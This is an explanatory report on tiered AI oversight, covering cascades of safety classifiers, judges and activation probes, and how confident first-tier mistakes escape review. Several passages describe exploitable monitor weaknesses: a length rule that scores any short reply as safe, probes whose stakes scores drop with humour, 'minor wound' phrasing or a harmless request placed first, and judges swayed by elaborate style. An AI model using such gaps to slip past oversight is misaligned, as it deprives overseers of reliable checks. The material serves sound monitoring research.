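# Unequal error costs in tiered AI oversight and the under-scrutiny of safety judgments

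## How tiered evaluation works and what can go wrong

Tiered evaluation checks the outputs of AI systems in stages. A cheap first evaluator checks every item, settles most of them, and passes the rest to a stronger, more expensive evaluator, which may be a larger model or a person. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and passing an item up is called escalation. Companies use cascades to moderate messages, screen chatbot requests for misuse, and grade the answers of models under development. The method saves money because most items are easy. It is weakest on items that look easy but aren't, especially when a wrong verdict could hurt somebody.

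### Judges, safety classifiers and their cost

A judge is a language model that evaluates outputs, for instance by picking the better of two candidate answers to a question. A safety classifier is narrower. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as separating safe from unsafe content in a particular area of risk. Older classifiers learn the boundary from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the written policy the labels are based on. Some newer ones take the policy as input and reason about the content before labelling it, which takes more time and computing power.

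A safety-relevant item, or "safety case", is one where a wrong evaluation could lead to harm. Engineers use "safety case" differently, to mean a written argument that a system is safe.

Running the best available evaluator on everything is expensive. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-6 as a judge at about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, and that cost recurs with every new version of the model under test. JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible label, cost $0.044 per 1,000, which is 277 times less. Its median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6.

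Safety monitoring has to keep up with live traffic, so its costs grow with use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction can up to double the cost of running the service. Smaller monitors cost less, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that a filter built on Claude 3.5 Haiku still added about 25% to the cost of running the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some of its launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning. Human review is even harder to scale. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), a paper on judges that defer when unsure, treats a million pairs of answers as more than people could practically label.

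Some developers still choose full coverage. OpenAI, for example, monitors all tool-using activity in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost".

### How a cascade runs

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) presented an early cascade of language models for answering questions. The cascade matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

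The cascade that Li and colleagues built from JEV and GPT-6 illustrates the steps of tiered evaluation. JEV takes a question with two answers and returns the probability that each answer is the better one. It does this once for each order of the answers, and the cascade averages the results. The more probable answer is the verdict, and its probability is the confidence. If the confidence reaches a fixed escalation threshold, in this case 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the pair goes to GPT-6, which judges it without seeing JEV's answer and gives the final verdict.

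On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, the cascade escalated 31% to GPT-6 and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone. It judged 93.4% of the pairs correctly, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. A cascade can be more accurate than its second tier because the two judges err on different items. The escalated pairs included 85% of JEV's errors. GPT-6 did not review the remaining 15%, roughly 22 wrong verdicts among some 1,100 accepted ones. Escalation also does not always correct an error. On JudgeBench, a test set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions, GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors.

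Safety classifiers often use two thresholds. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues first used a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors and so adds very little computation. Items that score below the lower threshold are labeled harmless, and those above the upper one are labeled harmful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the items in between. When Flash classified about 8% of items, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

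The designer chooses how wide to make the uncertain band. In the safety pipeline of *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a wider band escalates more items, which raises the cost and lowers the share of misses. Around a decision point of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates only scores between 0.10 and 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 escalates all scores from 0 to 0.30.

A cascade can have more than two tiers, and it can end without a verdict, leaving the item for a person to handle. *Trust or Escalate* runs from a small model through an intermediate one to GPT-4, and abstains if none is confident enough. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, recommend allowing abstention in fields such as medicine, law and finance, where avoiding mistakes often matters more than saving money.

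*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes a router, which examines an incoming item and picks one model for it, from a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and escalates if the response seems inadequate. The router therefore chooses before there is any response to examine, a limit that *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) contrasts with the cascade's ability to switch models after seeing a response. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a router for judges. Before the judge produces anything, the router chooses between a plain verdict and reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps first.

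The distinction matters for safety because a router can send a dangerous-looking request straight to the strongest evaluator, without a cheaper model having to be unsure first. A cascade has more information, since it can use the first model's verdict and confidence, but if it escalates only when that model is unsure, it misses confident mistakes. Working systems also combine the two approaches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the subject, and a reasoning model then reviews that content whether or not the first tier is unsure about the harm.

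### Two kinds of error, and calibration

The system can miss a hazardous item by accepting it as safe, or raise a false alarm by treating a harmless item as hazardous. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and on 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. This can make sense for a safety system because attacks are very rare in real traffic, so even a small false-alarm rate would affect a great many innocent users.

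Under-triage gives a severe case less scrutiny than it needs, and over-triage gives a mild case more than it needs. The terms come from emergency medicine, and trauma care has explicit limits on both. A lower-tier evaluator can still judge an under-triaged item correctly, but if it makes a mistake, no one else will review the item to catch it.

How well a threshold works depends on calibration, the agreement between a judge's confidence and its actual accuracy. If a judge is well calibrated, the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Many judges are poorly calibrated. *Trust or Escalate* compared GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, with the majority view of human annotators on a benchmark of chatbot answers. The model agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs of answers, and its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high.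 The much smaller Mistral-7B was off by 37 points. Asking a model to state its confidence in words or numbers did not solve the problem in that study, and Moslem and Kelleher report other experiments in which stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness.

JEV did better. Across three benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that it was right on 94.7% of items when its confidence was at least 0.9, but on only 55% when its confidence was below 0.6. With an overconfident judge, the same 0.9 threshold would let through many wrong verdicts.

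### What a second tier never sees

However good the second tier is, it can't correct the first tier's mistaken acceptances, because it never checks those items. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured the resulting loss on web traffic, where a lightweight first stage ranked all requests by suspicion and forwarded the top 20% to a stronger screen. In one test, the training data contained no examples of path traversal, an attack that tries to reach files outside a website's public folders. The stronger screen flagged 99% of these attacks when it checked all the traffic. With a simple first stage that scored short sequences of text, the cascade flagged 19%.

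Better first stages recovered most of the loss. The figure rose to 79% with a small language model as the first stage and to 97% with a set of rules. But with the rules, the cascade flagged only 29% of another type of attack, attempts to get around a login. The rules gave 80% of these attempts a suspicion score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic, so they did not count as difficult by the first stage's measure.

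The same problem occurs outside security. *WebOverlay* (2026) used a lightweight detector to choose which web pages to send to a better model that looked for pop-ups and similar overlays. Halving the number of pages sent to the better model lost about a third of the real overlays, and the paper recommends running that model on every page where a missed overlay would do damage later.

Overall accuracy can hide losses of this kind. If 100 of 10,000 items are hazardous, a first tier that accepts everything as safe is 99% accurate but misses every hazard.

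If a first tier screens 10,000 items, 100 of them hazardous, and flags nothing, it makes 100 errors and is 99% accurate. A tier that catches 90 of the hazards but raises false alarms on 5% of the harmless items makes 505 errors (10 misses and 495 false alarms), so its accuracy is just under 95%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would prefer the tier that flags nothing. But if one miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, that tier's errors do as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, compared with 1,495 for the tier that catches 90 hazards.

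The tier that accepts everything can be perfectly calibrated and still miss every hazard. Suppose it attaches 99% confidence to each verdict. Its calibration on these items is perfect, because 99% of its verdicts are right. With a threshold of 0.9, a cascade escalates nothing and all 100 hazards pass. With a threshold above 0.99, it escalates all 10,000 items and saves no money. No threshold escalates only some of the items, because they all have the same score. Sending 1,000 items chosen at random to a flawless second tier would catch 10 hazards on average.

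A useful first tier must score hazardous items differently from harmless ones, and someone still has to choose the cut-off for escalation. Li and colleagues chose theirs to keep the cascade within two percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy, a rule that counts every error equally. They point out that if the costs of error were known, the threshold would follow from the cost of a wrong verdict relative to the cost of escalating. A 1% chance of error is tolerable when the worst outcome is an undetected pop-up, but much harder to accept when the item is a request for help with an attack. A confidence score of 0.99 does not distinguish between these cases.

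## How much deliberation safety judgments receive

A tiered evaluator gives safety items too little scrutiny only if its routing step rates them as easy. Several studies have tested part of this premise by measuring how much safety verdicts improve when a judge reasons before answering, and most find a small gain. There is far less evidence on how often safety items reach the more careful tier, or on how many hazards the evaluator misses when they don't.

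### What reasoning adds to a safety verdict

Much of the evidence comes from RewardBench, a public test set for judges. Each item has a prompt and two responses, and the judge has to pick the better one. In some of the 740 safety pairs, the prompt is dangerous or offensive and the better response is a refusal. In others, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the better response is a helpful answer. A judge that prefers the harmful answer has in effect missed a hazard, and one that prefers a needless refusal has raised a false alarm.

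Zhang and colleagues, whose router chooses between a plain verdict and reasoning mode, first measured how reasoning affected accuracy. They tested three judges from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from 2025, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model judged the same pairs in both modes, so model size and training could not explain any difference. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding across RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The gains in safety and general knowledge were small, and in some cases reasoning lowered accuracy.

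Individual cases suggest that reasoning helped when the judge had something to check. In one maths problem, the plain judge preferred the more detailed of two solutions although it contained a counting error, while the reasoning judge redid the sum and found the mistake. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the plain judge chose the right response, while the reasoning judge brought in side issues and chose the wrong one. Telling a refusal from harmful instructions usually requires little calculation, so it is more like the medical question than the maths problem.

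Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, made a similar comparison with smaller Qwen3 models and published the figures by category. They showed every RewardBench pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The table gives their results for the 4-billion-parameter judge. The last column is calculated from the others, using the compute for one plain verdict as the unit.

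| RewardBench category | Plain accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning | Compute relative to plain | Points gained per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.47 | 2 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.87 | 21 |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.50 | 7 |
| Maths and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.45 | 13 |

Someone who could use only a limited amount of reasoning, and who ignored stakes, would use it on difficult chat first, then on maths and code, then on safety. With the smaller judges, there would be little reason to use it on safety. Reasoning raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety pairs from 71.6% to 71.7%, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's from 47.8% to 48.1%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

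Reasoning improves average accuracy on safety pairs, but it also introduces some errors. Jayarao and colleagues compared the two modes pair by pair and found that both were right on 81.5% of safety pairs and both wrong on 9.6%. The reasoning mode alone was right on 6.2%, and the plain mode alone on 2.7%. Among 1,000 safety pairs, the plain judge would therefore make about 158 errors. Reasoning would correct 62 of them, leave 96 and add 27 new ones. It corrects 39% of the plain judge's errors in safety, compared with 57% in difficult chat and 90% in maths and code.

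Reasoning did make the safety verdicts more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the plain judge kept its verdict on 88.9% of safety pairs and the reasoning judge on 93.4%. When they added a line claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, consistency was 90.3% without reasoning and 93.7% with it. This has some value in a safety evaluator, since people will try to manipulate it. The accuracy gain also extended beyond English. On a sample of a multilingual version of the benchmark, reasoning raised average safety accuracy from 78.6% to 83.0%, and accuracy fell in only one of the 23 language versions, Vietnamese.

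Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a system should use the plain mode for easy cases and escalate judgments that are "reasoning-heavy or safety-critical". Their figures support escalating reasoning-heavy judgments much more strongly than escalating safety-critical ones, which has to be justified by the stakes as well as the gain in accuracy.

Even with reasoning switched on, the judges wrote less when judging safety. The 4-billion-parameter judge used less than a third as much compute to generate text on safety pairs as on maths and code. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in other data. Reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a plain verdict on WildGuardMix, a safety set, and 11.2 times as many on the more general Magpie Ultra. The safety reasoning may have been shorter because there was little to work out, and not because it was careless.

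### Why a router trained on accuracy ignores the cost of a miss

The router built by Zhang and colleagues, called RACER, shows how small gains turn into low spending. Its underlying objective gives each verdict a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The router tries to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost within a budget. A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price, λ, on each unit of cost and to raise it until the spending fits the budget. If *p* is the chance of a correct verdict and *c* is its cost, the router should then choose reasoning for an item when:

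*p*(reasoning) − *p*(plain) > λ × (*c*(reasoning) − *c*(plain))

If a plain verdict takes 1 unit, reasoning adds 2.4 units on WildGuardMix and 10.2 on Magpie Ultra. If λ is 0.01, reasoning must therefore raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than 2.4 percentage points on a typical safety item, and by more than 10.2 points on a general one, to be worthwhile. The threshold is lower for safety items because their reasoning is shorter.

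Safety items still often fall short of this threshold. A gain of 3.5 points, like the one in the table, would be enough at λ = 0.01. If a tighter budget doubled λ to 0.02, the threshold would rise to 4.8 points and the item would get a plain verdict. A gain of zero fails at any positive λ, and a negative gain would fail even if λ were zero.

The inequality has no term for harm. Correcting a wrong verdict earns a reward of 1 whether the verdict lets through a clumsy poem or instructions for a weapon. If someone decided that a miss was a thousand times worse than they had thought, the router would still make the same choices. To change them, a designer would have to weight the left-hand side by how harmful an error would be.

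Routers often face items unlike those in their training data, so RACER's training procedure gives extra weight to items on which the judge did badly. At the setting used for the main benchmark tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. The factor is the same for every subject and does not reflect how much any item matters.

The training data may further bias the router against using reasoning for safety judgments. Half of the 40,000 training items were maths and code, which Zhang and colleagues added because reasoning-heavy subjects were scarce in the other half. The router also reads a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses, so it can pick up the topic and could in principle learn that reasoning is rarely worthwhile for safety.

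It is unknown whether RACER learned this. On held-out data resembling its training set, it matched or beat a judge that always reasons, with roughly half the compute. The paper reports accuracy and compute at each budget, but not the share of safety pairs sent to reasoning or the number of harmful responses the plain mode accepted. That a router like this uses too little reasoning on safety is an inference from its objective and the small gains.

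Zhang and colleagues also report a contrary result in the same paper. When they prompted the judge models to decide whether each pair needed reasoning, models of every size answered yes more than 99% of the time. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this approach cost more than six times as much as the plain mode, but it wouldn't have deprived safety items of scrutiny. Where safety judgments are neglected, the cause is more likely to be a rule that someone designed to save money.

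### How a cheap judge handles refusals

A cascade escalates to a different and stronger model, which could help more than extra reasoning from the same one. For refusals, the best evidence is Li and colleagues' comparison of the cheap judge JEV with GPT-6, which reports results separately for harmful and harmless requests. When the right response was to refuse a harmful request, JEV chose it 96.5% of the time and GPT-6 94.5%. When the right response was to answer a harmless one, JEV chose it 88.3% of the time and GPT-6 89.9%. The differences are small enough that JEV's lead on refusals could be due to chance.

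JEV kept pace where a judge could reach a verdict just by reading the text. It fell behind where the judge had to derive or check something, by about 13 points in code, 14 in maths and 28 in logic puzzles. Refusals belong to the first group. JEV's miss rate on them was 3.5%, against 5.5% for GPT-6, so sending every refusal pair to the expensive judge would not have reduced the total number of misses, though it might have corrected particular errors.

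JEV is less accurate when an answer's style is misleading. RM-Bench, another test set, presents good and bad answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. When the two answers shared a style, JEV was right on 85.4% of pairs. When the worse answer was more elaborate, its accuracy fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. JEV was also confident in some of these mistakes. Among pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would accept all of those errors without further review.

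Those totals cover every subject, and most of the shortfall was outside refusals. When the worse answer was written in an elaborate style, JEV trailed GPT-6 by more than 20 points in maths and in code. It trailed by only 0.3 points on harmful requests that called for a refusal, and by 9.6 on requests that deserved an answer. Within safety, an elaborate style therefore seems to lead JEV towards false alarms more than towards misses.

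The cascade escalated 25% of pairs on RewardBench and 65% on JudgeBench, but Li and colleagues' main results don't give a separate rate for safety pairs. Of the 1,500 RewardBench pairs, 381 were safety pairs. About 375 pairs were escalated, which could include anywhere from none of the safety pairs to nearly all of them. A low rate seems more likely given JEV's accuracy on refusals, but that is a guess.

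Paired comparisons are also limited as evidence, because picking a refusal over a harmful answer is easier than judging whether a single response is harmful. Many working safety systems have to judge single responses, often ones that neither cleanly refuse nor fully comply.

### Responses settled before any debate

A system for judging single responses provides both the clearest example of a safety shortcut and the best evidence that deliberation can help. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a judge from several copies of a small language model. One copy, the critic, argues that a response is unsafe, and another defends it. After up to three rounds, a third copy reads the exchange and scores the response's risk from 1 (completely safe) to 10.

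Many responses never reach the debate. The system gives any response shorter than 20 characters a score of 1. It also returns short responses as safe if they contain words such as "sorry" or "cannot". A language model then filters out obvious refusals from the remaining responses.

These shortcuts are sensible and probably right nearly every time, because a bare refusal contains nothing harmful and a short response has little room for dangerous detail. But the length rule doesn't depend on meaning. "Yes, that works." has 16 characters and would get the safest possible score, even if the user had asked whether a plan to hurt somebody would succeed. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the shortcuts are wrong. One of their tests removed the refusal screen along with two other components, so it does not isolate the screen's effect.

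Debate clearly improved the judge's agreement with human labels on the items that reached it. The researchers tested this on 11,100 responses, most of them produced by jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With Qwen3-14B as the underlying model, kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three. Further rounds lowered it slightly. The three-round version cost about 3.3 times as much as the version without debate.

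GPT-4o, now an old model, reached 0.76 in a single pass, so a stronger judge did as well as a long debate between weaker ones. Small specialised classifiers did much worse. ShieldGemma-9B reached 0.35, and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) performed at chance. Designers often put small models like these at the bottom of a cascade.

The type of item is one likely reason that deliberation helped so much here and so little on RewardBench. A jailbreak can hide a harmful request in a story, spread it over several turns or draw out only part of an answer, so the responses give a critic something to find. Human labelers judged 4.9% of responses harmful when attackers simply stated the harmful goal, and 58.8% under the most effective multi-turn attack. However, a debate also differs from private reasoning, and the underlying model was larger than most of the judges in the RewardBench studies.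 Nobody has run both methods on the same items, so the explanation based on item type is plausible but untested.

The human labels can also miss subtle harms. One person scored each response, and two more people reviewed it only if the scores from that person and two model judges were more than two points apart. If the first person and both models missed the same harm, the response kept a safe label, and any judge that agreed with the label would have been counted as correct.

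### Thinking and safety decisions in answering models

The doubts about reasoning also apply to models that answer users directly and must decide whether to comply or refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They chose harder test sets because the models already did very well on the standard ones.

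In the first test, a simple classifier used the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking, before it had written out any reasoning, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself predicted refusal much less well.

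The decisions might have been predictable early only because the prompts were clear-cut, so Ri and colleagues also cut the thinking off after the first 20% and generated several endings from that point. The endings nearly always led to the same decision. They then compared each model with thinking on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. The majority decision was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of prompts.

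Thinking made three of the four models more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made the fourth more likely to refuse both, so no model improved on both kinds of prompt. The effect was mostly like moving a classifier's threshold, which trades one kind of error for the other. This can be useful when misses are much worse than false alarms, but only if the threshold moves towards refusal. A designer can also usually move a threshold without generating thousands of extra tokens.

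Between 15% and 34% of the models' reasoning traces showed apparent deliberation, switching at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches, 71% to 92% depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

A judge's task is different, because it reads a finished response, which may contain evidence that the prompt did not. The four models were also of moderate size, with at most about 20 billion parameters. Still, the study gives reason not to treat the length of a model's reasoning as a measure of how much scrutiny an item has received, since a long safety trace can leave the outcome unchanged.

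### Is it a mistake to withhold reasoning?

All this supports a serious objection to the idea that safety judgments get too little deliberation. Escalating an item reduces harm only if the higher tier gives better verdicts. Higher stakes make any improvement more valuable, but if reasoning corrects no errors on balance, it is worth nothing, however much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If reasoning makes verdicts worse, higher stakes are a reason to avoid it. In either case, a router that gives safety items a quick verdict would be working correctly, and the money would do more good in maths and code, where reasoning corrects most of the errors.

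The objection is stronger because a written rubric improves accuracy more than reasoning does and takes less compute. Jayarao and colleagues gave the plain 4-billion-parameter judge a short list of what to check and what to penalise. Its accuracy on safety pairs rose from 84.2% to 95.3%, and compute rose by 26%. Reasoning without the rubric raised accuracy to 87.7% and compute by 50%. The overlap figures imply that a perfect router, always choosing whichever mode was right, would have scored 90.4%, about five points below the plain judge with the rubric. Giving the judge a strong model's answer for comparison also beat reasoning, at 90.0%, as did showing it seven worked examples, at 91.7%, though the examples increased the compute per verdict more than sevenfold.

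Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task itself. Safety evaluation applies a policy, and a judge that doesn't know the policy can't work it out by thinking longer. For example, how much detail about a dangerous chemical is too much depends partly on a decision that somebody has made.

The 95.3% overstates how well a judge would do in practice, though. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and the safety rubrics state whether the right response is to refuse or to answer. One begins by stating that the correct behaviour is to refuse dangerous requests, while another says that the prompts are safe and that models often refuse them needlessly. Outside the benchmark, an evaluator has to work out which kind of request it is facing, which is often the hard part. A single rubric covering both kinds would probably help less, but the study doesn't show how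 much less.

Rubrics also need a model that can follow them. With a rubric, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge improved from 71.6% to 84.5%, but the 0.6-billion-parameter judge fell from 47.8% to 44.0%. Rubrics and reasoning can be combined, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons using a written policy. Jayarao and colleagues report no results for a judge with both, so their study doesn't show whether reasoning becomes more useful when the judge is given the policy.

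The objection is right about escalation that improves nothing, but it measures improvement by average accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm alike. On the 1,000 safety pairs discussed earlier, reasoning corrected 62 errors and added 27, a 3.5-point gain in accuracy. The effect on harm depends on which of those errors were misses. If a miss does as much harm as 10 false alarms, and reasoning corrected only misses and added only false alarms, it would reduce harm by the equivalent of 593 false alarms. If it corrected only false alarms and added only misses, harm would rise by the equivalent of 208. The true effect is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the published figures.

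The average also depends on which items the test includes. A benchmark full of requests that should plainly be refused will make reasoning look useless, even if it helps with the few disguised requests that cause most of the harm. Results from the debate system suggest that this could matter a great deal, but they do not show how many disguised requests a low-compute first tier would accept with high confidence, or how many of those a stronger judge would catch.

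None of these studies reports misses by tier and category for a working cascade. Li and colleagues come closest among the judge studies because they give separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests, but those rates describe each judge working alone. A test like the one for web attacks in *Escalate or Close* could be run on harmful requests. It would record how many items of each kind were escalated, how many hazards the lower tier accepted, and how many the upper tier accepted as well. Part of this may not need a new experiment, because Li and colleagues kept both judges' outputs on their 381 RewardBench safety pairs, and the benchmark's labels show which pairs called for a refusal.

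## Difficulty, uncertainty and stakes as reasons to escalate

Whether a hazardous item reaches a stronger judge depends on what the escalation rule measures. Most rules measure how unsure the first tier is. This differs from how hard the item is, how much a second opinion would help and how much care the item deserves, though designers often treat it as a guide to all three. An item can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

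### Four quantities

Difficulty is how often the first tier errs on items of a given kind. Uncertainty is the chance of error implied by the first tier's reported confidence, so a verdict given at 95% confidence has an uncertainty of 5%, whether or not it is right. Stakes are the loss if the verdict is wrong. The value of escalation is the expected reduction in loss from replacing the first tier's verdict with the next tier's.

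Suppose a first tier judges 100 similar items at 95% confidence and gets 20 of them wrong. The difficulty, measured by the error rate, is 20%, and the uncertainty, measured by the tier's stated confidence, is 5%. A second tier then judges the same items. It corrects 6 of the 20 errors, repeats the other 14, and overturns 2 verdicts that were right. Escalating all 100 items therefore reduces the errors from 20 to 16. If each wrong verdict causes a loss of 50 units, escalation prevents an average loss of 2 units per item. If each causes a loss of 1 unit, it prevents 0.04.

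When misses and false alarms do equal harm, the calculation is:

value of escalation = stakes × [*P*(first tier wrong, second right) − *P*(first tier right, second wrong)]

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Signed Rescue Routing* that a cascade with a fixed number of escalations and equal stakes should escalate the items with the largest expected gain in accuracy. If it escalated an item with a smaller expected gain than one it left out, swapping the two would raise expected accuracy. Errors that both tiers make add nothing to the gain. If a miss does more harm than a false alarm, each kind of error needs its own weight.

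A second tier can only correct errors that the first tier made, so difficulty limits how many verdicts escalation can improve. But escalating a very difficult item can still be worth nothing if both tiers fail on the same items.

### Items that look easy

A cascade can measure how hard an item looks, but not whether its first verdict is wrong. The table below gives an example for each combination of apparent difficulty and stakes.

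| | Looks easy to the first tier | Looks hard to the first tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | A message begging friends to stop arguing about where to have dinner | A question about the quickest way to hide a body in the video game *Hitman* |
| High stakes | A message about a "minor wound" that goes on to mention a fever and red streaks spreading up the arm | A request for code that exploits a security flaw, from someone who claims to be testing their own network |

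A rule based on uncertainty escalates the two items on the right, including the *Hitman* question, even though the worst likely outcome there is that a player doesn't get a tip. The rule accepts the verdict on the wound, which could have a spreading infection.

The wound message looks easy because most messages that seem to describe minor wounds really do. Suppose the first tier marks 100 of them as needing no urgent care, each at 98% confidence, and is right about 98. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the cascade accepts all 100 verdicts, including the two wrong ones. Suppose also that a second tier would catch both errors, and that missing an urgent case does 1,000 times as much harm as escalating a message. If each escalation does one unit of harm, escalating all 100 would do 100 units of harm and prevent 2,000.

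The game questions could be far more difficult and still not be worth escalating. Suppose the first tier got 40 out of 100 wrong and the second tier corrected all 40. If each escalation used one unit of resources and each error did half a unit of harm, escalating all 100 questions would use 100 units to prevent 20 units of harm.

Many high-stakes items are as easy as they look. A first tier will correctly flag a blunt request for bomb-making instructions with high confidence. A cascade needs a signal other than confidence to distinguish this request from the wound message.

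### What existing systems escalate

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, escalate on only one kind of uncertainty. Their first tier is a reward model, which learns from human preferences to compare two answers. Its comparisons then guide the training of another model. A comparison can be uncertain because the choice is close, as when people disagree about which of two poems is better, or because the answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Xu and colleagues estimate the second kind separately, from how far a new pair lies from the training examples, and send the most unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge. They reason that the judge can help with unfamiliar pairs but may add little when the choice is close.

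This rule gave more accurate verdicts than escalating pairs at random with the same number of calls to the judge. It partly measures the value of escalation, because it ignores doubts that a second opinion is unlikely to settle. However, it assumes that the stronger judge is reliable on unfamiliar pairs, and it gives no reason to escalate a hazard described in familiar terms.

A router can also learn directly from cases where the second tier helped. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on labelled prompts and responses. They marked the items that the small model got wrong and the large one got right, and trained a router to recognise such items from the small model's internal representation. In one of their examples, the *Hitman* question, the small model called the answer harmful and the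 large one correctly called it safe.

Lee and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items the system flags. On one test set, the small model scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router would have scored 0.81 while using the large model's verdict on only 5.3% of items. It would have beaten the large model by keeping the small model's verdict wherever only the small model was right.

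The trained router was much less accurate than that, but it identified the marked items better than a rule based on the small model's uncertainty, with an average F1 score of 0.50 across six test sets compared with 0.35. Three standard methods of recalibrating the small model's confidence lowered the rule's score to between 0.26 and 0.31. Lee and colleagues explain that even perfect calibration wouldn't show which of the small model's errors a larger model would correct.

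Like the RACER router, both of these systems ignore stakes.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) set out to measure stakes. They define an interaction as high-stakes if a model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, such as when a user requests medical or investment advice. Using examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, they trained probes to recognise high-stakes interactions from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. On data from other sources, the probes ranked a random high-stakes item above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. The probes used about a millionth of the computation of comparable language-model monitors.

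McKenzie and colleagues escalate the items whose probe scores lie nearest the median, rather than everything the probe rates as high-stakes, and average the probe's score with the larger model's. This makes sense for labeling stakes accurately, because a second opinion is most likely to change the label on borderline items. But the cascade doesn't further examine conversations that the probe scores as clearly high-stakes, so an operator would need another stage to check whether the monitored model's responses to them were safe.

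The probes can also be wrong about the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that the probes sometimes misjudged serious situations when the text included phrases like "minor wound". Humour could lower the score of a high-stakes prompt, as could a phrase like "responsible money laundering". Placing a request for a Barcelona itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people could also lower the score. But a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit scored as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

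The best probe found 43% of high-stakes items and the best language-model monitor found 55% when false alarms were limited to 1%. The researchers suggest accepting many more false alarms when the only consequence is further analysis. The probes may perform worse in practice, because the tests left out the ambiguous cases that a working system would meet. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each test item from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7.

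Filtering by subject, as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm, avoids some of these problems. A filter for injuries could pick up the wound message even if the word "minor" made it seem trivial, though it would also escalate many messages about scraped knees.

### Predicting whether an expert would help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, kept the task of McKenzie and colleagues but changed the rule for escalating. Their first tier is a probe that reads the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The second tier, which they call the expert, is Google's much larger Gemma-3-27B. Each gives a probability that an item is high-stakes. For an item *x* whose true label is *y*, the delegation value is:

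*v*(*x*, *y*) = *P*expert(*y* | *x*) − *P*probe(*y* | *x*)

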